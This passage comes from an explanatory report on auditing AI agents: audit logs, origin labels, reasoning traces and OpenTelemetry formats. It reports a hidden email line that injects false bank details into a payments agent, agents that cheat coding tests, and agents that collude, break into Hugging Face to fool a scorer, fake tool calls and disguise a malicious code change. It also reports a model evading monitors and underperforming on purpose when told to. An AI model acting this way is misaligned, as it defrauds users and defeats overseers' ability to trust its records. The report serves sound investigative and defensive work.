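- 14 August: Microsoft tells him that it has no plans to disclose the problem.

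Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets security teams track a flaw. It first said that customers didn't need to do anything, and later that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. The fix was automatic, but customers who rely on the log in a lawsuit or an investigation would still need to know that older entries may be incomplete.

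The gap was probably at least a year old, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed it out at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The details of Microsoft's handling come mainly from Korman, whose company sells security products, but others confirmed that the log now works better. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a single test, with one prompt, after the fix. The tester asked for a summary with no link or reference, and the audit record listed the files.

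Neither Pistachio nor heise online gives a technical cause. The pattern suggests that the log's list of files came from the links in Copilot's answer. If so, the user's wording could change what the log contained. The scaffold should write the entry when it adds text to the context, before the model produces anything.

A firm can look for such gaps by planting a test file, asking the agent about it in several ways and checking the log each time. Documentation can't replace this test because it may be wrong. Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft's logs lacked some administrative actions for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, even though the company had documented them as logged.

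### Labels for origin and trust

The records of Dana's run have separate fields for origin and trust. Origin is where text came from, and the scaffold can usually record it without judging the content. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a design that uses origin to limit how text can influence a model. As the paper points out, an application already knows whether each piece of text came from the system prompt, the model's earlier output, the user or an outside document. The scaffold should save these labels when it assembles the prompt, because the boundaries may be hard to recover afterwards.

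A firm may later revise which sources it trusts. *Sleeper Channels* warns against trusting an entire channel, because some of the contacts on it may be untrusted. Even a supplier's genuine address is a poor reason to trust a message if a criminal has broken into the supplier's mailbox. If the log records where each input came from and which version of the trust policy applied, an auditor can apply a stricter policy to old runs.

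Summaries also have to keep the labels of the material they draw on. The firm's own sub-agent wrote the summary, so a label showing only who wrote it would have made the false bank details look internal. In *Sleeper Channels*, a summary inherits the labels of everything it summarises, and new untrusted material can only add to them. But labels accumulate, so once Dana's sub-agent had read one outside email, its whole summary would count as untrusted, including the parts that came from colleagues.

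*Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces individual values instead. It draws an arrow to each argument of a tool call from the user's request or the earlier calls that supplied it. For Dana's payment, the graph might look like this:

```
amount   4200  <-  list_approved_invoices
account  7731  <-  mail-search summary  <-  email msg_512
```

An investigator using the span tree had to match the digits by hand, but this graph would show the connection directly. If the source of a value is missing, *Agent-Sentry* treats the value as hostile. It also counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals a value has passed through, and treats two or more as a sign that an attacker has passed an instruction through several steps to hide its origin. But if the email had only persuaded the agent to pay a genuine supplier early, the amount and account would both have come from the firm's own records, and the graph would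 probably look normal.

Microsoft's audit records have two labels that could help. The sensitivity label records how confidential a file is, but not whether to trust it. The other label shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the resource. If it is false, the detector may have missed an attack, as it presumably would have with EchoLeak.

### Objections to keeping the text

Most of the 12 emails in Dana's run were unrelated to the false account. Their senders may have mentioned an illness or a pay dispute, and had no reason to expect an agent's log to keep a copy. If one of them asks the firm to delete a message, the firm has to find that copy too.

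Copilot can read only what the signed-in user can read, but if a log keeps copies of confidential documents, anyone who runs the logging system may be able to read them. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that showing this kind of content to administrators would be a major privacy violation, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest it. Storing the copies separately, with their own permissions, reduces both risks. Microsoft separates them to some extent by keeping the text of Copilot's responses in compliance records in the user's mailbox instead of in the audit record.

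Even a list of pointers carries legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, some of which Copilot may have opened only briefly while searching. An organisation might prefer not to have the list, but without it, it couldn't establish what a departing employee had read.

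Keeping full copies of the articles a web-browsing agent reads also raises a copyright concern, because the copies could become an unlicensed private library. Storing only the passages that entered the context would reduce this problem and the volume of data, though the log would still grow quickly. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that view certain kinds of material, such as content about weapons, which implies that a firm could delete other agents' logs sooner.

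Stored hostile text can also cause harm again. If Dana's firm asks a model to search its logs, that model will read the same hidden line the sub-agent read. This is sometimes useful, because the firm could replay the old run, as Vispute and Kadam propose, to find out whether a new model falls for the same email. The danger is greater when the model reading the log can take real actions or when people rely on its conclusions. For example, the email might contain the line "the supplier confirmed this account by telephone", and the model might repeat it as a finding.

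Origin labels should therefore stay attached to stored text, but they may not be enough, because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A model that reads logs should have no tools that can send messages, make payments or change the log, and a person should check the entries behind any important conclusion. The person should read the email as plain text, because an ordinary mail program would hide the white line again.

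## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Dana's firm can tell from the recorded email, configuration and payment call what its agent read and did, but not why the model accepted the new account number. The closest thing to an explanation is the model's reasoning trace, in which it works through the problem and plans its next step. The provider may release only a summary of the trace, or nothing.

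A model writes its reasoning trace while working toward a decision, but it fills in the "intent" field in Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record because the scaffold requires a reason. The trace is therefore more likely to contain what led to the decision, though it can still be wrong or incomplete.

### What actions leave open

Suppose the firm can read the sub-agent's trace from just before it wrote its summary. The table gives three invented versions.

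| The trace reads | What probably went wrong | A likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier has moved to a new bank. I'll report account 7731." | The model believed a false statement | Take bank details only from the supplier database |
| "This tells any assistant to use 7731, so I'll do that." | The model took text in an email as an instruction | Limit what outside text can make the agent do |
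| "This line looks odd, but my task is only to report what the emails contain." | The model noticed a problem and had no instruction to raise it | Tell sub-agents to flag suspicious material |

All three could lead to the same summary and payment. Ezell and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they tried to explain EchoLeak.

People make two claims about reasoning traces, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other. The stronger claim is that a trace is a complete and true explanation, so anything it leaves out played no part in the decision. The weaker claim is that a trace is useful evidence, because it often contains information that the actions lack, some of which an investigator can check.

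Vispute and Kadam make only the weaker claim for the reasons their agents report. They warn that a model may construct a coherent story afterwards, or produce plausible phrases with little content. The style of explanation also varies between model families, and a prompt that asks for more reasoning may only produce more words. They compare these reports to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported but remain central to audits in those professions. The comparison is fair as long as somebody also checks the reports against independent evidence, as a doctor's notes can be checked against test results.

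### Catching cheating

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks by making the automated tests pass without solving the problem. For example, it would have the program quit before the tests ran. The researchers used another language model as a monitor, which caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and about 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs.

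An agent's actions are often ambiguous, since code that skips a test to cheat looks much the same as code that skips a broken test for a good reason. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from this study in which the agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a simple method of monitoring reasoning to detect and catalogue cheating in its own tests. It concluded that the models were aware that cheating went against users' intentions, which would be hard to infer from code alone.

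These results support using traces as evidence, but they don't show that traces are complete. A monitor can detect misbehaviour from one incriminating sentence, and the rest of the trace could still omit a great deal. The 95% figure also applies to only one model and one kind of misbehaviour. Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, such as mentions of cheating, can make the reasoning less revealing.

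### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators relied on reasoning traces on a much larger scale after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a benchmark.

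Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The explanation runs as follows:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.
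2. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route.
3. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They hoped to find its code, or records of earlier runs, at Hugging Face.

The belief in step 2 was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had generated.

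Without the reasoning, an investigator would have had trouble discovering that belief. An agent that downloads a private set of old runs leaves the same record whether it is looking for answers or for clues about the scorer. The agent's purpose affects what OpenAI should fix, because better protection for the answers would have done little to stop agents that could already produce them.

### How sure the investigators were

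To study motives more systematically, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled each with every reason it found:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
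| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to settle which motive mattered more. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want old runs for clues about the scorer. The agents' ability to generate flags is probably better evidence than these percentages, because agents that can generate flags have little reason to steal answers, and this evidence doesn't depend on how a model labelled each transcript.

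METR is open about the weaknesses of this analysis:

- The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail, and the model made other errors that they took a while to notice.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.
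- About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.
- Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it, so a label such as "information about the scorer" may make a motive look more definite than it was.

The traces were also hard to read. The investigators were so unsure what one passage meant that they decided not to publish even a paraphrase. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages word for word, which limits how far outsiders can check their interpretation.

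The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. So they couldn't test whether it would still try to learn about the scorer after being told that nobody would read its transcript. The false belief fits the evidence well, but nobody has tested whether removing it would have prevented the attack.

The traces show more clearly whether the agents recognised that the attack was off limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Another identified the activity as malicious and stayed out, but a log of actions would show only that it took no part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did.

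### When the action log is the less reliable record

Investigators would normally use the log of actions to check an agent's reasoning, but at Hugging Face they sometimes had to use the reasoning to check the log. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small experiment, though they acknowledge that more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

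The agents developed this technique because they expected the scorer to check their actions. They apparently didn't expect it to read their reasoning, and a search for agents that had altered their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Many openly discussed their plans to tamper. The reasoning was therefore useful partly because the agents didn't write it with a judge in mind, and an agent that did might write differently.

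The agents' actions were sometimes more revealing than their written reasoning. The malicious code change at Hugging Face was titled "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine technical check. The investigators' searches found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, so the title is stronger evidence of deception than most of what the agents wrote in their traces. A firm needs records of both actions and reasoning, along with some records that the agent can't alter.

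### What a trace can leave out

Anthropic tested the stronger claim, that a trace is complete, in a 2025 experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The method was simple:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint probably caused the switch.
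4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and R1 in about 39%. Most of the time, these models' traces left out something that had probably decided the answer.

The result also shows how little an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose Dana's firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the email caused the wrong payment, and the trace doesn't mention the email. If the model mentions a decisive influence only 25% of the time, and never mentions the email when it had no influence, the chance becomes:

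0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

So the estimate falls only from 50% to 43% when the trace doesn't mention the email. A trace that did mention it would be much stronger evidence, because the model would be unlikely to bring up the email unless it had influenced the action.

Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Multiple-choice questions also differ from an agent's work. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but an attack that takes days involves plans too long to carry out without writing them down. This probably explains why the traces from the Hugging Face attack were so informative while those in Anthropic's test left out so much.

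Dana's case is closer to the multiple-choice test. Copying an account number from an email into a summary takes almost no reasoning, so the sub-agent could easily have done it without comment. The firm might find detailed reasoning about which invoices were due but no mention of the change of bank.

### GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning may also become less informative as models change. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its monitorability, the degree to which someone reading a model's reasoning can detect its misbehaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths.

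OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives several findings:

- Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.
- It has more control over what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports that the score for this rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model with a higher score can more easily keep something out of its trace.
- When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to perform certain acts of sabotage.
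- OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The last point fits the explanation above for Anthropic's result. It is less reassuring for a payments agent than for one that plans a long attack, because an agent needs little reasoning to pay the wrong account.

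OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when instructed, but an agent paying invoices would have no such instruction. OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned, meaning it more reliably stays within what people have authorised. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if monitors that read the reasoning raised some of those flags, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. The overview doesn't give enough detail to separate the two.

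Part of the concern is Astra's looped architecture, which repeats some internal computation before producing the next piece of text, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the trace. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. The safety experts in Fortune (2026) were more cautious about its effect on Astra itself, but they worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

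OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. If Dana's firm changed models, its traces could become less informative even though the log format stayed the same. An auditor comparing traces from before and after the change would need to know which model wrote each one, or might mistake less revealing reasoning for fewer problems.

### Checking a trace against other records

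An investigator can treat each statement in a trace as a lead and look for a record that would confirm or contradict it. With invented statements, the checks for Dana's payment might be:

| Statement in the trace | Record to check | What the check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| "An email gives the account as 7731." | The text that entered the sub-agent's context | Whether the email exists and contains that number |
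| "I compared the account with the supplier list." | The tool calls | Whether the agent ever opened the list |
| "Dana has approved the change of bank." | The approval record | Whether she did, and what the prompt showed her |
| "The invoice is overdue, so I should pay today." | The invoice system | Whether the invoice was overdue, but not whether that was the reason |

The last row shows the limit of this method. Records can confirm the facts a model cites, but those facts may not have influenced its decision.

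To find out what did influence the agent, the firm can adapt Anthropic's test by rerunning the March configuration many times on the original email and on a copy without the hidden line. If account 7731 appears regularly in the first set of payments and never in the second, the hidden line caused the wrong payments in those tests, whether or not any trace mentions it. The original trace is still useful because it may show which line to remove. Without it, the firm might have to test each of the 12 emails in turn.

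Vispute and Kadam suggest a check that takes less work and covers many runs at once. If an agent says it is ruling out a fault in the system that looks up network addresses, for example, the log should contain a test for that fault. A firm could count how often the stated purpose matches the next action, though Vispute and Kadam have not yet published figures. A high match rate would show only that the agent does what it says it will do, because an agent that followed the instruction in Dana's email could announce the payment to 7731 and then make it.

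## Should reasoning traces be kept, and who can keep them?

Checking a trace requires its text, which Dana's firm may never receive. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the raw reasoning of the models they host. Customers could get up to three substitutes: a summary, an encrypted copy that only the provider can read, and a count of the tokens the model used for reasoning.

### What the providers return

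The table draws on OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models, by default for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request |
| Encrypted copy | By default when OpenAI doesn't store the response | With each block of reasoning | With each block of reasoning |
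| Token count | Separate figure | Part of the billed output | Separate figure |

The encrypted copy lets an agent continue its reasoning after a tool call. The scaffold sends the copy back with the tool's result, and the provider's server decrypts it for the model. A deployer can save the copy but can't read it.

A firm that accepts a recent model's default settings therefore gets no readable reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and finding a 600-character signature (Anthropic's name for the encrypted copy of the reasoning) with no text beside it.

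According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two models that Anthropic tested with hints in 2025, so outsiders could have repeated that test on the same text that Anthropic read. With a newer Claude model, they could test only the summaries.

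### What reaches the deployer's log

An empty reasoning field can have several causes:

- The firm never asked for summaries.
- The request was simple, so the model did little or no reasoning.
- The provider withheld the text for safety reasons. Anthropic marks these cases with a separate type of block that holds only encrypted data.
- The summary failed to appear. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that seems to come from the company's staff confirms that the older o3 models sometimes left it out, particularly when a request included tools. Agents nearly always include tools.

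The log should therefore store the summary setting, the block type and the token count. A count of zero suggests that the model didn't reason, while a count of 4,000 with no text means that it reasoned but its reasoning was hidden.

A model can also lose its earlier reasoning partway through a run. OpenAI removes it when a conversation moves to a different family of models and, starting with GPT-6.2, when the scaffold rewrites an earlier part of the conversation, such as an old tool result. A field in the response gives the reason for each removal. Anthropic's newest models run a similar check, which may cause the request to fail with an error. So if Dana's firm wants to mask account numbers, it should mask them in the stored copy and leave the live conversation unchanged.

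Falling back to another model can have the same effect. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's encrypted reasoning, so after a switch from Fable to Opus, Opus would finish the task without it. An investigator would need a log entry to notice the loss.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the operator has everything the model writes. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight gpt-oss models put their raw reasoning in a separate channel called `analysis`, a feature that its hosted models "will not offer" for the time being.

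The operator still has to save the reasoning as the model writes it. OpenAI tells developers to drop it from later prompts once the model has given its final answer, so a log assembled from prompts would not include it.

Dana's firm could run its payments agent on such a model and keep every trace. The firm would then be choosing the model partly for the log's sake, and would have to protect the traces itself.

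### Why people want to keep them

Ezell and colleagues want developers to store reasoning traces because a trace may state a false assumption or an unwanted plan outright. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning. An investigator can therefore see the trace only if the provider or the deployer has kept it.

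Developers also need old transcripts for their own reviews. Anthropic discovered its models' April break-in only in July 2026, from transcripts it had kept. Even summaries can help, and Google advises developers to read them to understand failures and improve their prompts.

Researchers who want companies to preserve monitorability are concerned with how companies train and design models. A company could address that concern without keeping traces, by having a monitor read the reasoning live and then discarding the text. But stored traces would show whether reasoning had become less informative in real use, whereas fresh tests can compare two models only while both are still running.

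### Objections and replies

Providers mainly object to releasing the reasoning text. They worry about distillation, which means training one model on another's output so that it cheaply gains some of the same abilities. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. OpenAI describes its rules for removing reasoning as "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says more broadly that it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse, and several of its recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning.

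This is a good reason not to send raw reasoning to every customer, since a provider can't easily tell a payments firm from a rival posing as one. But it does little to justify deleting the provider's own copy, because a provider can open its records to investigators without releasing them to competitors, as METR's visit to OpenAI showed.

Users' privacy is a stronger argument for deletion. The sub-agent's trace could repeat anything in the 12 emails it read. It could also add guesses, for example that a colleague's absence sounds like an illness. Storing traces under the same restrictions as the emails would deal with the repetition. The guesses are harder to deal with. If the colleague asked the firm to delete her data, a search for her name wouldn't find a trace that referred to her only as "the sender", as it might. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider shouldn't keep the text.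 Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting which customers qualify for these agreements.

A company's lawyers may also prefer that no trace exists, because traces contain unfinished and false statements that someone could later present as admissions. If the sub-agent had written that the hidden line looked odd, the supplier's lawyer might quote this as proof that the firm knew about the fraud, although no person at the firm had read it. A trace can also relate only loosely to the result. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for the capital of France considers adding a hint of the city's charm, at least according to the summary of its reasoning, and then answers in one plain sentence.

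The firm can reduce this risk by labelling traces as unverified model output and storing them with the actions that followed. Deleting them also carries a legal risk. The payment to account 7731 would still be in the bank's records, but the firm would have lost text that might show a criminal had deceived its agent. The sentence about the odd line would also be the most useful one for preventing a similar payment.

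Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep reasoning text. OpenAI estimates that a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If Dana's firm made 10,000 model calls a day with an average of 5,000 reasoning tokens, at about four characters per token, it would store 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. Reasoning takes less space than prompts because each piece needs storing only once. The firm has also already paid for the reasoning, since all three providers charge for reasoning tokens whether or not they show the text. Protecting the traces and paying people to read them would cost more than storing them.

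The last objection is that logging will make reasoning traces unreliable as evidence, because models may learn to write what the reader wants if somebody reads and grades their reasoning. The danger comes mainly from training, and storing a trace doesn't train a model. A provider could keep stored traces, and any scores a monitor gives them, out of its training data, but customers can't check whether it does.

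Hiding the raw text from customers may help keep it candid, because the company has less reason to train the model to make it polite or reassuring and can polish the summary instead. But a model might also change what it writes because it expects a reader, much as the agents at Hugging Face faked tool calls to fool the scorer. If models come to expect investigators to read their reasoning, their traces may become less candid, and keeping the logs out of training wouldn't prevent that.

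### Options short of keeping everything

Dana's firm can't store the raw text of a hosted model, but it can combine several partial records. For the response that requested the payment, its log might contain:

```
reasoning_of:    response resp_204, payments-agent
raw_text:        not returned by provider
provider_ref:    rs_5510, expires 15 April
encrypted_copy:  restricted store, in_0878
summary:         "Paying the approved invoices with
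                 the latest supplier details"
summary_by:      a second model, at the provider
tokens:          1,240
removed_before:  none
stated_reason:   "Invoice approved. Account from
                 mail-search summary."
```

#### A reference to the provider's copy

This protects the provider's secrets and keeps the original wording, but it leaves the evidence under the control of a company that may be partly at fault. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. A contract could require the provider to preserve a named trace and show it to an independent investigator, though a customer as small as Dana's firm may not be able to negotiate that term.

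The reference is also useless once the provider deletes the text. A provider could keep traces briefly and extend the period after an incident, but the copy in the record above expires 12 days before the supplier complains. For payments, the period should be longer than suppliers usually take to chase a missing payment.

#### The encrypted copy

Saving the encrypted copy would avoid the deadline. The firm would hold the encrypted text and the provider would hold the key, so neither could read the reasoning alone once the provider had deleted its own copy. This could work even under OpenAI's zero-retention terms, since OpenAI sends customers on those terms the encrypted reasoning by default. After a serious incident, the provider could decrypt just the relevant item for an investigator.

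But the providers designed these blocks for continuing a conversation, and this use would need their agreement. The provider would also have to keep its old keys, possibly for years after it retired the model. Sending the block back and asking the model to explain it wouldn't solve the problem, because the model might refuse, and any answer would be new text rather than the original reasoning.

#### The summary

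A summary is the easiest readable record to get, and it gives a rival less to train on. But it is another model's account of the reasoning, and at Anthropic the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The summary in Dana's record, "the latest supplier details", could describe a model that believed the false bank details or one that had doubts and paid anyway. An investigator needs to know which, and the summary could have dropped the few words that would show it. The `summary_by` field shows readers that the wording isn't the agent's.

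#### A stated reason

The firm can also have the agent write a reason for each consequential action. For example, it could make the reason a required argument of the payment tool, so that no payment goes out without one. The firm would own the text, which would be short, searchable and available for any model. Vispute and Kadam argue for recording such reasons during the run, but they assume that an analyst has the full text of every model response. Customers of hosted models don't have the reasoning, which strengthens the case for a separate field.

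The stated reason is a new output, though, not the original reasoning. Asking for a reason can also change the choice, since a model that has to explain a new account number might look at it more closely. The extra scrutiny would be welcome, but the firm would be recording a slightly different agent from the one it ran before.

Some of Anthropic's models already write something similar. Between tool calls, they can write a short progress update telling the person watching the agent what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these updates from reasoning, but the two look the same in the response if a developer asks for summaries of everything. A beta setting returns only the updates as readable text, so a log could label them correctly. The updates are too irregular to serve as the firm's record of reasons, because the model may skip any of them and writes fewer in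 long chains of tool calls.

Asking a model to copy its internal reasoning into the payment call could trigger a refusal. Asking for one fact about the payment is less likely to, and the answer gives the investigator something to check. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows a log from an email agent in which a model decides whether it is time to ask a person for approval. The model's stated reason cites an earlier event in the log, with its time, which a reader can look up.

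For Dana's payment, the tool could require the model to record where the account number came from. If the entry was "mail-search summary", as in the record above, a simple rule could hold the payment until someone had checked with the supplier. If the entry was wrongly "supplier database", the payment would go out, but the firm could find the error by checking the database, without knowing the model's reasoning.

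## How far have logging tools converged, and what do their formats leave out?

Dana's firm can add any field to its own payment tool, such as the source of an account number, but other companies' software won't recognise the field's name. Shared names let an outside investigator search the records without first learning the firm's own terms. Most logging tools for AI agents are moving towards OpenTelemetry's conventions, though some follow them much more closely than others.

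### How the formats came together

The first tools for logging language models made up their own names for the data they recorded. OpenLLMetry and OpenInference, two open-source collections of instrumentation, both used the prefix `llm`, while Langtrace used its own. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, dates this period to 2023 and early 2024. OpenTelemetry already had a common way to send the data, but if a tool stored a token count under one name and the backend looked for another, the dashboard showed zero without reporting an error.

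According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI dates from April 2024. Its first versions were thin, and Groves notes that they had nothing for tools, agents or retrieval. In January 2025, Robbins and Molkova (2025), both at Microsoft, still described the conventions as in development, along with the project's first AI instrumentation library, for OpenAI's Python software. The project also abandoned an early design that produced a separate event for every message, because long conversations filled the backend with small records that were hard to search. The later versions came quickly:

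| Version | Main changes for AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New structure for chat history; `gen_ai.system` becomes `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| 1.38 | Evaluation results, tool definitions |
| 1.39 | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans, counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Reasoning tokens, workflows, separate client and internal agent spans |
| 1.42 | All AI conventions move to their own repository |

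OpenTelemetry moved its definitions of AI attributes in June 2026. Datadog (2026) explains that the working group can now publish changes without waiting for the release cycle of OpenTelemetry's other conventions. The old pages mark the attributes as deprecated because the definitions have moved, not because OpenTelemetry has abandoned them.

### Are the conventions stable?

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry gave the status of its whole set of GenAI conventions as "Development", and the span for a model call had the same label. Some websites nevertheless give the impression that the conventions are finished. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026), for example, claims that those for client spans "exited experimental" early in the year. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the new repository on 21 August and found the conventions still in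 development, with no official release. Datadog's monthly newsletter, *OpenTelemetry News*, has not listed a release among its highlights since the conventions moved to that repository, though its summaries are short enough to have missed one.

Part of the confusion may come from OpenTelemetry's promotion in May 2026 to the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project. That level applies to the project as a whole and doesn't make its AI conventions stable.

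The missing release can also make a log harder to interpret years later. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability Tester* advises teams to set their instrumentation to a specific version of the conventions. Without a numbered release, a team using the new repository has to record the exact commit, a saved state of the repository's files. If Dana's firm doesn't record it, an investigator may have to guess what some of the attributes meant in March.

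### Who uses the format

Backends have readily adopted the format. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* tells customers to use OpenTelemetry's conventions for Honeycomb's view of agent runs, and Groves lists Datadog and Grafana among the companies building dashboards for those conventions. Several agent frameworks, including Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework and AWS's Strands, now produce OpenTelemetry spans without an add-on.

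Groves also graded 13 software packages on how well they follow the conventions as of May 2026. He calls the grades personal and doesn't publish his tests, and his employer sells a backend that benefits from consistent data. Still, the faults he reports are specific enough for others to check. The last column of this table applies some of them to Dana's case.

| Package | Fault | Possible effect on the record |
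|---|---|---|
| OpenInference, Langfuse | Replace standard names with their own | A search by standard names finds nothing |
| OpenLIT | Attaches tool calls to the parent span | A rule that keeps every trace with a `send_payment` span drops Dana's |
| AgentOps | Stores messages in an older, numbered layout | A filter that masks the standard message fields misses the emails |
| Spring AI | Stores every value as text | The backend may be unable to add up token counts |

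Three other packages (Pydantic AI, Strands and Microsoft's framework) were close to the full specification. Some grades may already be out of date. Groves criticised Vercel's AI software kit for relying mainly on its own names, but the release notes for Vercel's *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0* list an integration for the standard conventions.

Projects with older formats are also moving toward OpenTelemetry's. OpenLLMetry began to replace its `llm` prefix with `gen_ai` in early 2026. Datadog reports that Arize, the company behind OpenInference, has offered to donate its instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. The code covers four programming languages and is downloaded millions of times a month. The offer does not include OpenInference's vocabulary, so OpenTelemetry's names would remain the standard.

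The fullest record of a coding agent's activity may never reach a backend. Claude Code saves session logs to the developer's disk, where McCanna found signatures without reasoning text. A firm that wants these logs has to collect them, and should do so promptly, because an agent that can run shell commands on that machine may be able to change them.

### What convergence does not guarantee

Two tools that support OpenTelemetry may still follow different versions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says older instrumentation should keep producing the version it already uses unless the user opts in to the latest one through a setting. This keeps existing dashboards from breaking, but new users who accept the defaults get old field names. Groves found that OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still defaulted to a format derived from version 1.28, which predates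 most of the work on agents and tools.

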